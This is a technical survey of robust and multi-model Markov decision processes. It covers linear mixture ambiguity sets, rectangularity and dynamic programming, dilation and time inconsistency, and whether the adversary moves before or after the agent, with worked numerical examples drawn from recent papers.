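Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, measured how much averaging the models reduces return on several problems with a persistent model. They considered only policies that depend on the current state and time, so the agent could not remember its history. The current state is still evidence about the model, because some models make that state more likely than others do.

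Their algorithm tracks the joint probability $b_{t,m}(s)$ that model $m$ is true and the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$. It computes these weights forward in time under the current policy $\pi$,

$$b_{t+1,m}(s')=\sum_{s,a}P_m(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,b_{t,m}(s),$$

then works backward, choosing in each state the action with the highest value under the weights there. It repeats both passes until the policy stops improving. The result may be only a local optimum, because a better policy might require changes in several states at once.

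On a pest-control problem with 51 states and 1,000 models, planning with the averaged model gave a mean return of −704. Keeping the models separate but weighting them by the prior in every state gave −542, and Su and Petrik's algorithm gave −361. On a smaller version, the returns were −2,147, −1,915 and −1,067, in the same order. Averaging did little harm on a river-swimming problem, where it gave 201 against 204, and none on an inventory problem, where the returns tied at 323.

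### The linear mixture model

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, put the ambiguity set around weights of the per-step kind. They assume $d$ known basis models $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d$ and unknown weights $\theta_h^0$ for each step $h$, which are non-negative and sum to one. The nominal transition model is

$$P_h^0(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\theta_{h,i}^0\,\phi_i(s'\mid s,a).$$

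At each state, action and step, the adversary may replace $\theta_h^0$ with any weights $\theta$ within a chosen radius:

$$\mathcal{U}_h(s,a)=\Big\{\sum_i\theta_i\,\phi_i(\cdot\mid s,a)\;:\;D(\theta,\theta_h^0)\le\rho\Big\}.$$

The basis models themselves stay fixed. The robust value of an action then follows from the values one step later:

$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\min_{\theta:\,D(\theta,\theta_h^0)\le\rho}\;\sum_i\theta_i\,v_i(s,a),\qquad v_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\phi_i(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

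Here $v_i(s,a)$ is the expected future value if basis model $i$ governs the next transition. With a total variation radius, the adversary shifts weight from the models with the highest $v_i$ to the one with the lowest. It did the same with a belief over environments, but now it shifts the weights separately at every step and in every state.

Suppose a delivery robot has to descend a ramp and then slide over a door sill. The floor under each obstacle is slippery or sticky with equal probability, independently of the other. The robot gets down the ramp with probability 0.9 on a sticky floor and 0.5 on a slippery one. These probabilities are reversed at the sill. The nominal probability of passing both obstacles is $0.7\times 0.7=0.49$.

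With a radius of 0.1, the adversary makes slippery floors more common at the ramp and sticky floors more common at the sill. The robot then passes each obstacle with probability 0.66, and both with probability 0.436. If the adversary had to use the same weights at both obstacles, it could lower the probability of passing both only to $0.66\times 0.74=0.488$. Most of the loss therefore comes from letting the adversary change the weights between obstacles.

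If the whole building had one kind of floor, the robot would succeed with probability $0.9\times 0.5=0.45$ on either kind. An adversary who could change only the belief about the floor would then have no effect.

Liu and Xu motivate their set by supposing that the real environment keeps the mixture form but has different weights. The nominal weights at a given step are the same for every state and action, but the adversary's weights can vary across them, so the set includes transition models that no single weight vector per step could produce. This freedom makes the set rectangular, which allows the step-by-step equation above.

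### Comparison with sets drawn around next-state distributions

The more common ambiguity set contains every next-state distribution within a given radius of the nominal one, regardless of structure. Liu and Xu show that when the radius is measured in total variation, this set always contains the mixture set of the same radius. Their proof uses the same inequality as the proof for groups.

They illustrate the difference with three next states and two equally weighted basis models:

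$$\phi_1=(0.7,\,0.1,\,0.2),\qquad \phi_2=(0.1,\,0.7,\,0.2),\qquad P^0=(0.4,\,0.4,\,0.2).$$

Shifting the weights moves probability only between the first two states, so the mixture set is a line segment. For a weight radius of 1/8, Liu and Xu say the smallest total variation ball covering the segment has radius 0.1. But the basis models they print are 0.6 apart in total variation, so a weight shift of 1/8 moves the next-state distribution by $0.6/8=0.075$, and a ball of that radius is enough. A radius of 0.1 would need basis models 0.8 apart. Either ball contains distributions outside the segment, such as $(0.3625,\,0.3625,\,0.275)$.

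How much this matters depends on the values of the next states. The table gives the lowest expected value the adversary can reach.

| Values of the three states | Nominal | Mixture set, weight radius 1/8 | Covering ball, radius 0.075 | Ball with radius 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 8 | 8 | 7.25 | 6.75 |

In the first row, the adversary benefits from moving probability from the first state to the second. The mixture set allows this, so its structure gives no benefit over the covering ball. In the second row, the adversary benefits from reaching the third state more often, but no choice of weights can do that. The mixture set is less cautious than the ball only about changes that the basis models rule out. If the basis models are identical, the set contains only the nominal model.

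Comparing sets by their smallest covering ball also favours the mixture set from the start, because a large enough ball can always cover the segment, but the segment cannot cover a ball that extends away from it, however large the weight radius.

A mixture set can also reproduce the unstructured set. If each basis model leads with certainty to a single next state, the weights are the next-state probabilities, so a ball around the nominal weights is also a ball around the nominal next-state distribution. Next-state distributions usually differ across states and actions, so the nominal weights must differ too. Liu and Xu allow for this by using one weight for every combination of state, action and next state. A problem with five states and 16 actions then needs 400 weights. This makes the model fully general but loses the advantage of having only a few weights.

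Factor-based sets, usually called $d$-rectangular, use a different structure. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, define them for transition models of the form

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\psi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(s').$$

The known weights $\psi_i(s,a)$ depend on the state and action, and they combine the factors $\mu_{h,i}$, which are unknown distributions over next states. The adversary may move each factor within its own total variation ball, whereas in the linear mixture model it changes the weights.

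The worst version of a factor is the one with the lowest expected value of $V_{h+1}$, and this expected value does not depend on the current state or action. At a given step, the same factors are therefore worst for every state and action, so the adversary gains nothing by varying them across states. In the linear mixture model, the adversary can gain by varying the weights, because the basis models differ from state to state and the worst weights can too.

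Liu and Xu illustrate a three-state case in which the smallest factor-based set covering the mixture set is strictly larger. They stress that this does not make mixture sets less conservative in general. The two models require different prior knowledge, and neither class of transition models contains the other. An engineer who has several trusted simulators can use them as basis models. If the engineer instead knows which states and actions behave alike, but not where they lead, that knowledge is closer to what the factor-based model requires.

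### How much data the agent needs

Liu and Xu study an agent that learns from $K$ recorded episodes in the nominal environment and cannot collect more. It uses regression to find the weights with which the mixture best predicts the recorded next states. It then considers every weight vector that is statistically consistent with the data, along with an ambiguity set around each one. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over both, to allow for estimation error and a change in the environment.

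With high probability, this policy's robust value falls short of the best possible by at most the bounds below, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

| Distance between weights | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Total variation | $dH^2C/\sqrt{K}$ |
| Kullback–Leibler | $dH^2C\,e^{H/\underline{\lambda}}/(\rho\sqrt{K})$ |
| Chi-squared | $d(\sqrt{\rho}\,H^3+H^2)\,C/\sqrt{K}$ |

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The constant $C$ is large if the records poorly cover the situations that arise under the best robust policy and its worst-case transitions. The chi-squared divergence is $\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2/\theta_i^0$. The quantity $\underline{\lambda}$ is an assumed lower bound on the multiplier attached to the radius in the adversary's optimisation problem. All three results also assume that every possible next state has at least some minimum probability.

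Under total variation, halving the bound takes four times as many episodes, and doubling the episode length takes sixteen times as many for the same bound. The Kullback–Leibler bound can grow exponentially with episode length. It also grows without limit as the radius approaches zero, where the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, so the bound must be loose for small radii.

None of these bounds contains the number of states or actions except through logarithms and $C$. For unstructured sets, Chen and colleagues report sample requirements proportional to the number of state–action pairs. With total variation, however, a robust learner needs fewer samples than an ordinary one once the radius $\sigma$ exceeds $1-\gamma$. The reduction is by a factor of about $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 for a radius of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99. It occurs because the adversary narrows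 the range of values across states, which makes the estimates less noisy. With the chi-squared divergence, robustness does not reduce the number of samples needed, and a large radius increases it.

The total variation bound for linear mixtures does not contain the radius, so it does not shrink as the radius grows. Bounds for online learning in robust linear models do shrink. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) cites an algorithm whose total shortfall over $K$ episodes is of order $dH\min\{1/\sigma,H\}\sqrt{K}$, where $\sigma$ is the radius, if the data cover the problem fully. The corresponding lower bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. For episodes of 50 steps and a radius of 0.2, the factor $\min\{1/\sigma,H\}$ is 5 instead of 50. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) obtains the same dependence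 on $d$ and the radius for factor-based sets, with one more factor of $H$. It is unclear from the existing bounds whether linear mixture sets allow a similar reduction.

The algorithm behind Liu and Xu's guarantees is also impractical because it relies on a planning step that they cannot compute efficiently. They tested two simpler methods that estimate the weights and then apply the robust equation backward from the last step. The guarantees do not cover these methods.

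### A test with five states

The test problem has three steps and 16 actions. An agent starts in one state and tries to reach a goal that pays 1 per step, while avoiding a failure state from which it cannot escape. In one natural reading of the settings, each action fixes a probability $p$ of 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6. The three basis models differ in what happens from the start:

- under the first, the agent fails with probability $p$ and otherwise reaches an intermediate state;
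- under the second, it reaches the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise the intermediate state;
- under the third, it reaches the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise fails.

In the main experiment the training weights were $(0,\,0.9,\,0.1)$. Liu and Xu trained on 500 episodes of random actions and then changed the first step's weights to $(q,\,1-q,\,0)$, with $q$ between 0 and 1. They used total variation radii of 0.35 and 0.7. They averaged the reward over 100 test episodes and repeated the experiment ten times. The non-robust policies deteriorated sharply as $q$ grew, and all the robust policies outperformed them for large changes.

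Liu and Xu plot the rewards as curves, but the transition probabilities also give exact expected returns, assuming the agent uses $p=0.6$ after the first step.

| First action | $q=0$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.6$ | 1.77 | 1.17 | 0.57 |
| $p=0.45$ | 1.68 | 1.23 | 0.78 |
| $p=0$ | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

The non-robust policy uses $p=0.6$. With exact weights and a total variation radius of 0.7, the robust equation gives $p=0.45$, which does 0.09 worse than $p=0.6$ at $q=0$ and 0.21 better at $q=1$. At a radius of 0.35 it still gives $p=0.6$. It never gives $p=0$, although that action is best for any $q$ above 0.29, because the adversary could move weight to the third basis model, where an agent with $p=0$ always fails. The test environments give that model no weight, so the robust policy loses performance by guarding against a change that the experiment never makes.

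The results for the other two distances are harder to interpret. The training weight on the first basis model is zero, and an adversary limited by a Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared radius cannot raise a weight from zero. With exact weights, these adversaries could not reproduce the experiment's change, and their robust policies would be identical to the non-robust one. Any advantage these policies showed must have come from errors in the estimated weights or in the numerical optimisation. A second experiment avoids the problem by training with weights of $(0.1,\,0.8,\,0.1)$. There the robust methods did better in most cases, including, again, all those with large changes.

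### When no mixture matches the true dynamics

Suppose a self-driving car has basis models for cautious and aggressive drivers. Any mixture of the two predicts that the other driver will speed up between 20% and 60% of the time, and that drivers who speed up more often are more dangerous. No choice of weights describes a distracted driver who hasn't noticed the car, because that driver never speeds up in response to it but still hits it if it turns.

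A larger radius for the mixture weights does not protect against an error that all the basis models share. In the three-state example, suppose the third state is a crash with value 0 and the other two have value 10. Both basis models give the crash a probability of 0.2, so the robust value is 8 even if the adversary can choose any weights. If the true probability is 0.275, the expected value is 7.25, and if it is 0.5, the expected value is 5. Restricting the adversary to the weights makes the policy less cautious here because it treats the crash probability as known exactly. This is an advantage if the basis models are right, but if they are wrong, the robust value can be higher than the true expected value.

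Liu and Xu leave open how errors in the basis models affect robust policies, and how to construct good basis models for complex tasks such as simulated robots. A simple bound covers small errors. Suppose that at every state, action and step, the true next-state distribution is within total variation $\eta$ of some member of the ambiguity set, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. An error at step $h$ can then reduce the expected future return by at most $\eta(H-h)$, since only $H-h$ steps remain. Summing over the episode gives

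$$V^{\text{true}}\;\ge\;V^{\text{robust}}-\frac{\eta H(H-1)}{2}.$$

With three steps and $\eta=0.05$, the guarantee weakens by at most 0.15 out of a possible 3. With 50 steps and $\eta=0.01$, it could weaken by up to 12.25 out of 50. Basis models that look accurate for one step may therefore not support a useful guarantee over a long episode.

The designer can build this margin into the ambiguity set by letting the adversary choose the weights and then move the resulting distribution by up to $\eta$. This resembles the second radius for weights inside a group. In the crash example, a margin of 0.02 lowers the robust value from 8 to 7.8, while an unstructured ball of radius 1/8 gives 6.75. The policy therefore keeps most of the benefit of the structure without treating the basis models as exact.

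Data can help set the margin, but only for the environment that produced them. If the basis models predict 80 crashes in 400 recorded transitions and 110 occur, the difference is almost four standard deviations, which is strong evidence that the models are wrong. But in Liu and Xu's setting, the agent has no data from the environment where it will act. Even basis models that fit the recorded transitions perfectly may be inaccurate there, so the margin must be based on knowledge of what could change.

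## An adversary that moves once and an adversary that moves at every step

The delivery robot's guarantee was lower when the adversary could reset the mixture weights at each obstacle than when it had to keep the same weights throughout. Whether the adversary moves once or at every step can also change which policy is best, even if the set of beliefs stays the same.

Suppose the agent is in environment A or B, and the prior probability $p$ of A is between 0.3 and 0.7. A signal indicates the true environment with probability 0.7 in both A and B. After seeing the signal, the agent can bet on an environment, for a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, or take a safe action with a reward of 0.6.

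If the adversary must fix $p$ before the signal, an agent that bets on whichever environment the signal names has an expected return of

$$0.7p+0.7(1-p)=0.7$$

under every prior. No policy has a better guarantee, because at $p=0.5$ the signal leaves the agent only 70% sure of either environment.

Now let the adversary choose $p$ again after the signal. If the signal names A, the probability of A becomes

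$$\frac{0.7p}{0.7p+0.3(1-p)},$$

which runs from 0.5 at $p=0.3$ to 0.845 at $p=0.7$. The adversary picks 0.3, and a bet on A is worth 0.5. If the signal names B, the adversary picks 0.7, and a bet on B is worth 0.5. The agent therefore plays safe and gets 0.6.

If nature fixed the prior before the signal, the agent is giving up 0.1 to guard against a combination that cannot occur, because no single prior is both 0.3 and 0.7. The agent also loses its reason to gather information. Without any signal it would play safe and get 0.6, so the signal adds 0.1 against an adversary that moves once and nothing against one that moves again.

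### Dilation and time inconsistency

Before the signal arrives, the probability that it will be right is 0.7 under every prior. Afterwards, whichever environment it indicates, that probability could be anything from 0.5 to 0.845. Statisticians call this dilation, which means that the range of probabilities for an event gets wider whatever the agent observes. Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, repeat an example by Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The probability that the second toss lands heads is 1/2 before the first toss, but could be anything from 0 to 1 after it.

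Dilation is reasonable in itself, but it causes trouble for an agent that plans for the worst case. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes two games between a bookie and an agent that observes a variable $X$ and then chooses an action whose loss depends on another variable, $Y$. In one game the bookie picks a joint distribution from the set before anyone sees $X$, and in the other the bookie picks it afterwards. In equilibrium, an agent facing the early bookie uses the rule with the lowest worst-case loss, judged before seeing $X$. An agent facing the late bookie conditions every distribution in the set on the observed value of $X$ and then minimises the worst-case loss.

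When these rules differ, the agent's plan is time inconsistent, meaning that the best plan before the observation is no longer the best one after it. Grünwald and Halpern argue that the inconsistency is only apparent, because an agent that changes its plan has switched games. One rule is right for the game in which the adversary moves before the observation, and the other is right for the game in which it moves after.

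In one example, the agent observes $X$ and must then predict whether $Y$ is 0 or 1. It knows that $Y=1$ has probability 2/3 but nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related. Before the agent sees $X$, the best rule is to predict 1 whatever $X$ turns out to be, which is wrong a third of the time. Once it has seen $X$, the probability of $Y=1$ could be anything, so it predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability and is wrong half the time. The agent knows beforehand that this will happen for either value of $X$.

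There the best advance plan ignores the observation, whereas in the signal example the best plan relies on it. Grünwald and Halpern give a sufficient condition for ignoring the observation: for every distribution of $Y$ that the set allows, the set must also contain a joint distribution that keeps that distribution of $Y$ and makes $X$ independent of $Y$. The bookie can then make $X$ useless without changing the distribution of $Y$. The signal example doesn't meet this condition, because the signal is right 70% of the time under every prior.

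Sometimes the best advance plan uses the observation without conditioning on it. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens another door with no prize behind it, then offers a switch. If the prize is behind door 1, the host can open either door 2 or door 3, and nobody knows which he prefers. Always switching wins two thirds of the time whatever his preference. But if he opens door 2, the probability that the prize is behind door 1 could be as high as 1/2, which is the case if he always opens door 2 when he has a choice. Likewise, if he opens door 3, the probability could be 1/2 if he always opens door 3 when he has a choice. He can't do both, but a contestant who recalculates the worst case after seeing the open door assumes whichever habit is worse for that door, and so can count on winning only half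 the time.

Grünwald and Halpern then add a small penalty $\varepsilon$ for switching, which they apply in their calculation only when the switch fails. Always switching is still the best plan to make in advance. A contestant who conditions on what the host reveals switches with probability $1/(2+\varepsilon)$, just under a half, and one who ignores it never switches.

This matters for controllers that replan after each observation, because replanning can change the game without the designer noticing. At the start, the controller plans to follow the signal, which guarantees 0.7. If it then conditions the whole set of priors on the signal and computes a new worst case, it plays safe and gets 0.6. It keeps the 0.7 guarantee only if it carries out the original plan.

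An advance plan can also be flawed, because it may prescribe a poor action after an event that doesn't happen in the worst case. In another example from Grünwald and Halpern, an agent guesses which of three values $Y$ takes. Under one distribution, $X$ is always 0 and every guess is wrong two thirds of the time. Under the other, $X=1$ with probability 1/2, in which case guessing 0 is wrong with probability 1/2 and guessing 1 is wrong with probability 3/5. The worst case is the distribution in which $X=1$ never occurs, so a plan that guesses 1 after $X=1$ has the same worst-case loss as a plan that guesses 0. The designer should choose the plan that guesses 0, which is optimal both before and after the observation.

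### Restoring consistency with a larger set

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed making the plans agree by requiring the set of distributions to be rectangular. With a single observation, the set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that takes the probabilities of the observations from one member and, for each observation, the conditional probabilities of what follows from any member. The adversary can then combine parts of different distributions freely. Grünwald and Halpern call the set of all such combinations the hull of the original set.

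In the signal example, the signal names A with a probability between 0.42 and 0.58, and when it does, it is right with a probability between 0.5 and 0.845. The same ranges apply to B. The hull therefore contains one distribution in which the signal is right half the time and another in which it is right 84.5% of the time. An agent that uses the hull plays safe before and after the signal and has a guarantee of 0.6. Its plan is consistent, but it discards the knowledge that the signal is right 70% of the time.

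Epstein and Schneider's model is known as recursive multiple priors, because the agent computes the worst case backward, one observation at a time. If $\mathcal P_X$ is the set of distributions over observations, $\mathcal P\mid x$ the set of conditional distributions after observing $x$, and $u(a)$ the payoff of action $a$, the value with one observation is

$$\min_{\mu\in\mathcal P_X}\;\sum_x \mu(x)\;\max_a\;\min_{q\in\mathcal P\mid x}\;\mathbb{E}_q[u(a)].$$

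In the signal example, the part after $\mu(x)$ is 0.6 for both signals, so the whole expression is 0.6.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that if a set equals its hull, every rule that is optimal after the observation is also optimal in advance. The converse also holds if every distribution in the set gives every observation a positive probability, which rules out the carelessness described above. They also report a related result by Epstein and Schneider that covers the agent's whole ranking of rules, not just the best ones. If the set is rectangular and all observations are possible, an agent that prefers one rule to another after every observation also prefers it in advance. Conversely, any agent whose preferences are consistent in this way behaves as if it were planning for the worst case over some rectangular set. Neither result implies the other. The first part of Grünwald and Halpern's theorem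 holds even if some distributions give an observation zero probability, but their theorem covers only a single observation.

The plans can agree even if the set isn't rectangular. Suppose $Y$ is either certain to be 0 or certain to be 1, and $X$ is an unrelated coin toss. This set isn't rectangular, because its rectangular hull also includes a distribution in which $Y$ always matches the coin. But the best rule is the same before and after the toss, because the coin carries no information about $Y$ under either distribution in the set.

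Timing also makes no difference if the adversary would make the same choice after every observation. In the left turn, the adversary does best when aggressive drivers are as common as possible, whether or not the oncoming car speeds up. With the prior between 0.1 and 0.3, it picks 0.3 at the start and never changes it, so edging forward has a guarantee of 1.1 with either timing.

### Rectangular sets and dynamic programming

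Dynamic programming solves a problem backward, one state at a time. For this to work, the worst case in a state must depend only on the values of the states that can follow. A rectangular set ensures this, because the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices elsewhere. The joint minimum over its choices then separates into a minimum for each state. If the choices are linked, the worst choice in one state may rule out the worst choice in another, so the agent cannot solve either state alone.

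Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, compare two forms of rectangularity. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. There is then always a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the current state. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions may depend on each other. An optimal policy can still depend only on the current state, but it may have to be randomised. For several common distances, the paper's algorithms solve s-rectangular problems orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than algorithms for ordinary Markov decision processes.

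For general ambiguity sets, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a single fixed policy, a result that Ho and colleagues credit to a 2013 paper by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. A small decision process built from a logical formula shows why. The formula is made of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The adversary sets a probability for each variable, and the variable is true with that probability each time the process tests it. Each episode picks a clause at random and tests its three conditions in turn. The agent makes no decisions and gets a reward of 1 if all three conditions fail.

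The adversary can reduce the expected return to zero only if every clause has a condition that is certain to hold. This requires values for the variables that make the whole formula true, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them in general. With a rectangular set, the adversary could make x true in one clause and false in the next, so the worst case would always be zero. That would be easy to calculate, but it would be the wrong answer for any formula that has no solution.

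Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and colleagues that s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are essentially the only ones for which dynamic programming works whatever the rewards are. An ambiguity set around the prior is usually not rectangular. It is still easier to handle than the general case because linear programming can find the worst prior for a policy with known returns, but finding the best policy remains hard.

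Rectangularity is also not always enough to make the step-by-step equation correct. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) examines 36 combinations of what the agent and the adversary may remember and how they may choose. Each side may use the whole history, the current state and time, or the current state alone. The equation is correct whenever the adversary may use at least as much information as the agent. If the agent can remember more, it may learn what the adversary has committed to, which the equation does not account for.

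Suppose that, before ten rounds begin, an adversary chooses which of two levers gives a reward of 1 in every round. The other lever gives nothing. An agent that picks a lever at random and switches if it gets no reward has an expected return of $0.5+9=9.5$. Under the robust equation, the adversary can choose the rewarding lever again in each round, so the value is $10\times 0.5=5$.

The equation would be correct if the adversary could also commit to a pair of levers that each pay half the time at random, because the agent would then have nothing to learn. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that the equation is correct for an s-rectangular set if the set is convex and the agent may randomise, regardless of what the agent or the adversary remembers. A convex set contains every per-step mixture of any two transition models in it. A list of separate environments is not convex, so an agent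 facing a fixed hidden environment may be able to do much better than the equation implies. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the equation is correct even without convexity.

When the agent can learn and the equation fails, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that explores and then exploits what it has found. Its performance approaches the optimum as the discount factor approaches 1, because the agent has more time to benefit from what it learns. In the lever example, the agent loses half a unit of reward on average while learning, however many rounds follow.

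### A Bellman equation for perturbed beliefs

Xu and colleagues apply rectangularity to beliefs. Their ambiguity set has a separate part for each belief that the agent might hold, and the adversary chooses from that part without regard to its earlier or later choices. They call this b-rectangularity and introduce it because the problem with a general ambiguity set is intractable. If $\hat g$ is the stored belief over groups and $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the actions at the current step, the equation is

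$$V(\hat g,s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g:\,\mathrm{TV}(g,\hat g)\le\rho}\;\sum_z g(z)\sum_m\mu_z(m)\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[r_m(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_m(s'\mid s,a)\,V(\hat g',s')\Big].$$

The next belief $\hat g'$ comes from applying Bayes' rule to the stored belief $\hat g$, not to the adversary's choice $g$. The adversary's choice affects the reward and transition probabilities at this step, but the agent then updates its belief as if no perturbation had occurred. (The equation printed in the paper has $s$ in place of $s'$ in the last term, but the paper's algorithm uses the new state.)

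The equation has exactly one bounded solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess. To see why, write $\mathcal{L}V$ for the right-hand side, and let $U$ and $V$ be two bounded guesses that differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere.

1. Fix the action probabilities $\pi$ and the adversary's belief $g$. Using $U$ in place of $V$ changes the expression by at most $\gamma\delta$, because it averages the next values with weights that sum to one and multiplies the average by $\gamma$.
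2. Let the adversary choose the worst $g$ for each guess. If two functions of $g$ are never more than $\gamma\delta$ apart, neither are their lowest values.
3. Let the agent choose the best $\pi$. By the same reasoning, the highest values are also at most $\gamma\delta$ apart.

Therefore

$$\|\mathcal{L}U-\mathcal{L}V\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|U-V\|_\infty,$$

and Banach's fixed-point theorem gives the rest. With $\gamma=0.9$, fifty rounds reduce the error to about half a percent of its original size. Xu and colleagues prove the inequality by comparing the two guesses at the equilibrium choices of the agent and the adversary. Their argument bounds the difference in one direction, and exchanging $U$ and $V$ bounds it in the other.

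The proof works for any rule that computes the next belief from the stored one, even a wrong rule. It therefore shows that the calculation converges, but not that it converges to the robust value for a hidden environment that stays fixed. The adversary in the equation can favour one group at one step and another at the next, whereas in the comparison of four robust values it perturbs the belief only once. That comparison therefore doesn't automatically apply to solutions of the equation.

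The signal example shows the effect of leaving the stored belief unperturbed. Each environment is its own group, the nominal prior is 0.5, and the radius is 0.2. The table gives the lowest value of a bet on A after several consecutive signals for A.

| Signals naming A | Stored belief in A | Prior was really 0.3 | Xu and colleagues' equation | Perturbed belief carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
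| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

In the last column, the adversary lowers the belief by 0.2 before the first signal and again after every update, and the agent updates from the lowered belief. Each signal only offsets the previous perturbation, so the agent always plays safe. Under Xu and colleagues' equation, the agent instead starts betting after two signals.

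If only the prior is wrong, however, the equation makes the agent too cautious as evidence accumulates, because the effect of a wrong prior fades while the adversary can always move the belief by another 0.2. The bet's lowest value stays below 0.8, so an agent with a safe action worth 0.85 would never bet, however many signals it saw.

The same radius can also be too small. Suppose the nominal prior of A is 0.1 and the true prior is 0.3, a difference of 0.2. After two signals for A, the stored belief is 0.38 but the correct belief is 0.70. The difference has grown to 0.32, which is larger than the adversary's radius, so the equation no longer covers the original error.

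In the left turn, the equation makes the car less willing to gather information. At radius 0.1, the adversary first raises the probability of an aggressive driver from 0.2 to 0.3, so the oncoming car fails to speed up with probability 0.68. The stored belief after that observation is 0.11, which the adversary raises to 0.21, and turning is then worth 1.16. Edging forward has a robust value of

$$0.68\times1.156+0.32\times1-0.1\approx1.006,$$

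compared with 1.1 when the adversary moves only once. Waiting returns 1, so the car still edges forward, but it switches to waiting at a radius of about 0.102 instead of 0.15.

### Whether the adversary sees the agent's action

Even within one step, the result can depend on who moves first. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, distinguish an adversary that sees the agent's current action from one that doesn't. In their model, the next state is $f(x,a,w)$, where $x$ is the state, $a$ the action and $w$ random noise. The adversary chooses the distribution $\psi$ of the noise. If it sees the action, the equation is

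$$u(x)=\max_a\Big\{r(x,a)+\gamma\,\min_{\psi}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\psi}\big[u(f(x,a,w))\big]\Big\}.$$

If it doesn't, the agent chooses a distribution $\phi$ over actions and the adversary must respond to the distribution as a whole:

$$u(x)=\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\phi,\,w\sim\psi}\big[r(x,a)+\gamma\,u(f(x,a,w))\big].$$

Randomising doesn't help against an adversary that sees the action, because the adversary can respond to each draw. In the bandit with three actions, the best mixture of $a_0$ and $a_2$ had a guarantee of 7.33. If the adversary saw the draw, it could lower the probability of $m_0$ to 0.2 when the agent plays $a_0$ and raise it to 0.6 when the agent plays $a_2$. Both actions would then return 4.4, so the agent would do better with the safe action, which returns 5.

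The linear mixture model in the previous section lets the adversary choose separate weights for each action, which is equivalent to letting it see the action before choosing. In Xu and colleagues' equation, the adversary picks one belief for all actions, so it chooses without seeing the action.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a shop that orders stock each day. An adversary that sees the order can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Customers usually don't know how much the shop has ordered, so an adversary that chooses demand from the stock level alone is more realistic. In their 2024 paper, they recommend the adversary that sees the action for highly competitive settings. They also use it for an investment portfolio, where the market may respond to the agent's trades. For a factory that makes goods to order, they suggest that customers' arrival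 times shouldn't depend on the working speed the factory has just chosen.

Policies are less cautious when the adversary cannot see the action, but they may be harder to compute and learn. With a Wasserstein ambiguity set and $n$ observations of the noise, however, the error in the estimated values shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ whether or not the adversary can see the action. For an adversary that cannot see it, this result covers only problems with finitely many actions.

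### Timing in partially observable problems

In an (s,a)-rectangular problem where the agent sees the full state, the agent's best guarantee is the same whether the adversary fixes the transition probabilities once or chooses them again on every visit. The agent has an optimal policy that needs no memory, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice. This equivalence can fail when the agent has only partial information. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives an (s,a)-rectangular example in which the agent's best guarantee is $66\tfrac23$ if the adversary must keep its choice and $65\tfrac12$ if it may choose again. An agent with partial information usually needs memory, and the adversary can exploit this by adapting its later choices to earlier observations.

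The order of moves matters more in another of their examples. The agent is guaranteed 150 if the adversary commits before the agent acts, but only 30 if the adversary responds to the action. These numbers fit a game in which the adversary picks $q$ between 0.1 and 0.9, one action returns $300q$, and the other returns $300(1-q)$. An adversary that moves first does best with $q=0.5$, which makes both actions return 150. An adversary that moves second can always reduce the chosen action's return to 30.

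Bovy and colleagues call the degree to which the adversary's choices become permanent "stickiness", and they illustrate it with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade causes an unknown but constant drift, so the adversary should choose it once. Wind keeps changing, so the adversary may choose again at every step. In an intermediate case, a city tries out different positions for monitors in no-fly zones and then makes them permanent, so the adversary can put off its final choice for a while but must eventually commit to one.

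This choice is easy to get wrong. Bovy and colleagues examined six earlier methods for robust POMDPs. Four solve the problem for an adversary that moves after the agent and can change its choice at every step, and the other two use an adversary that commits at the start. One of the first four papers defines its problem with a single fixed but unknown model, but its algorithm solves the problem with a changing model.

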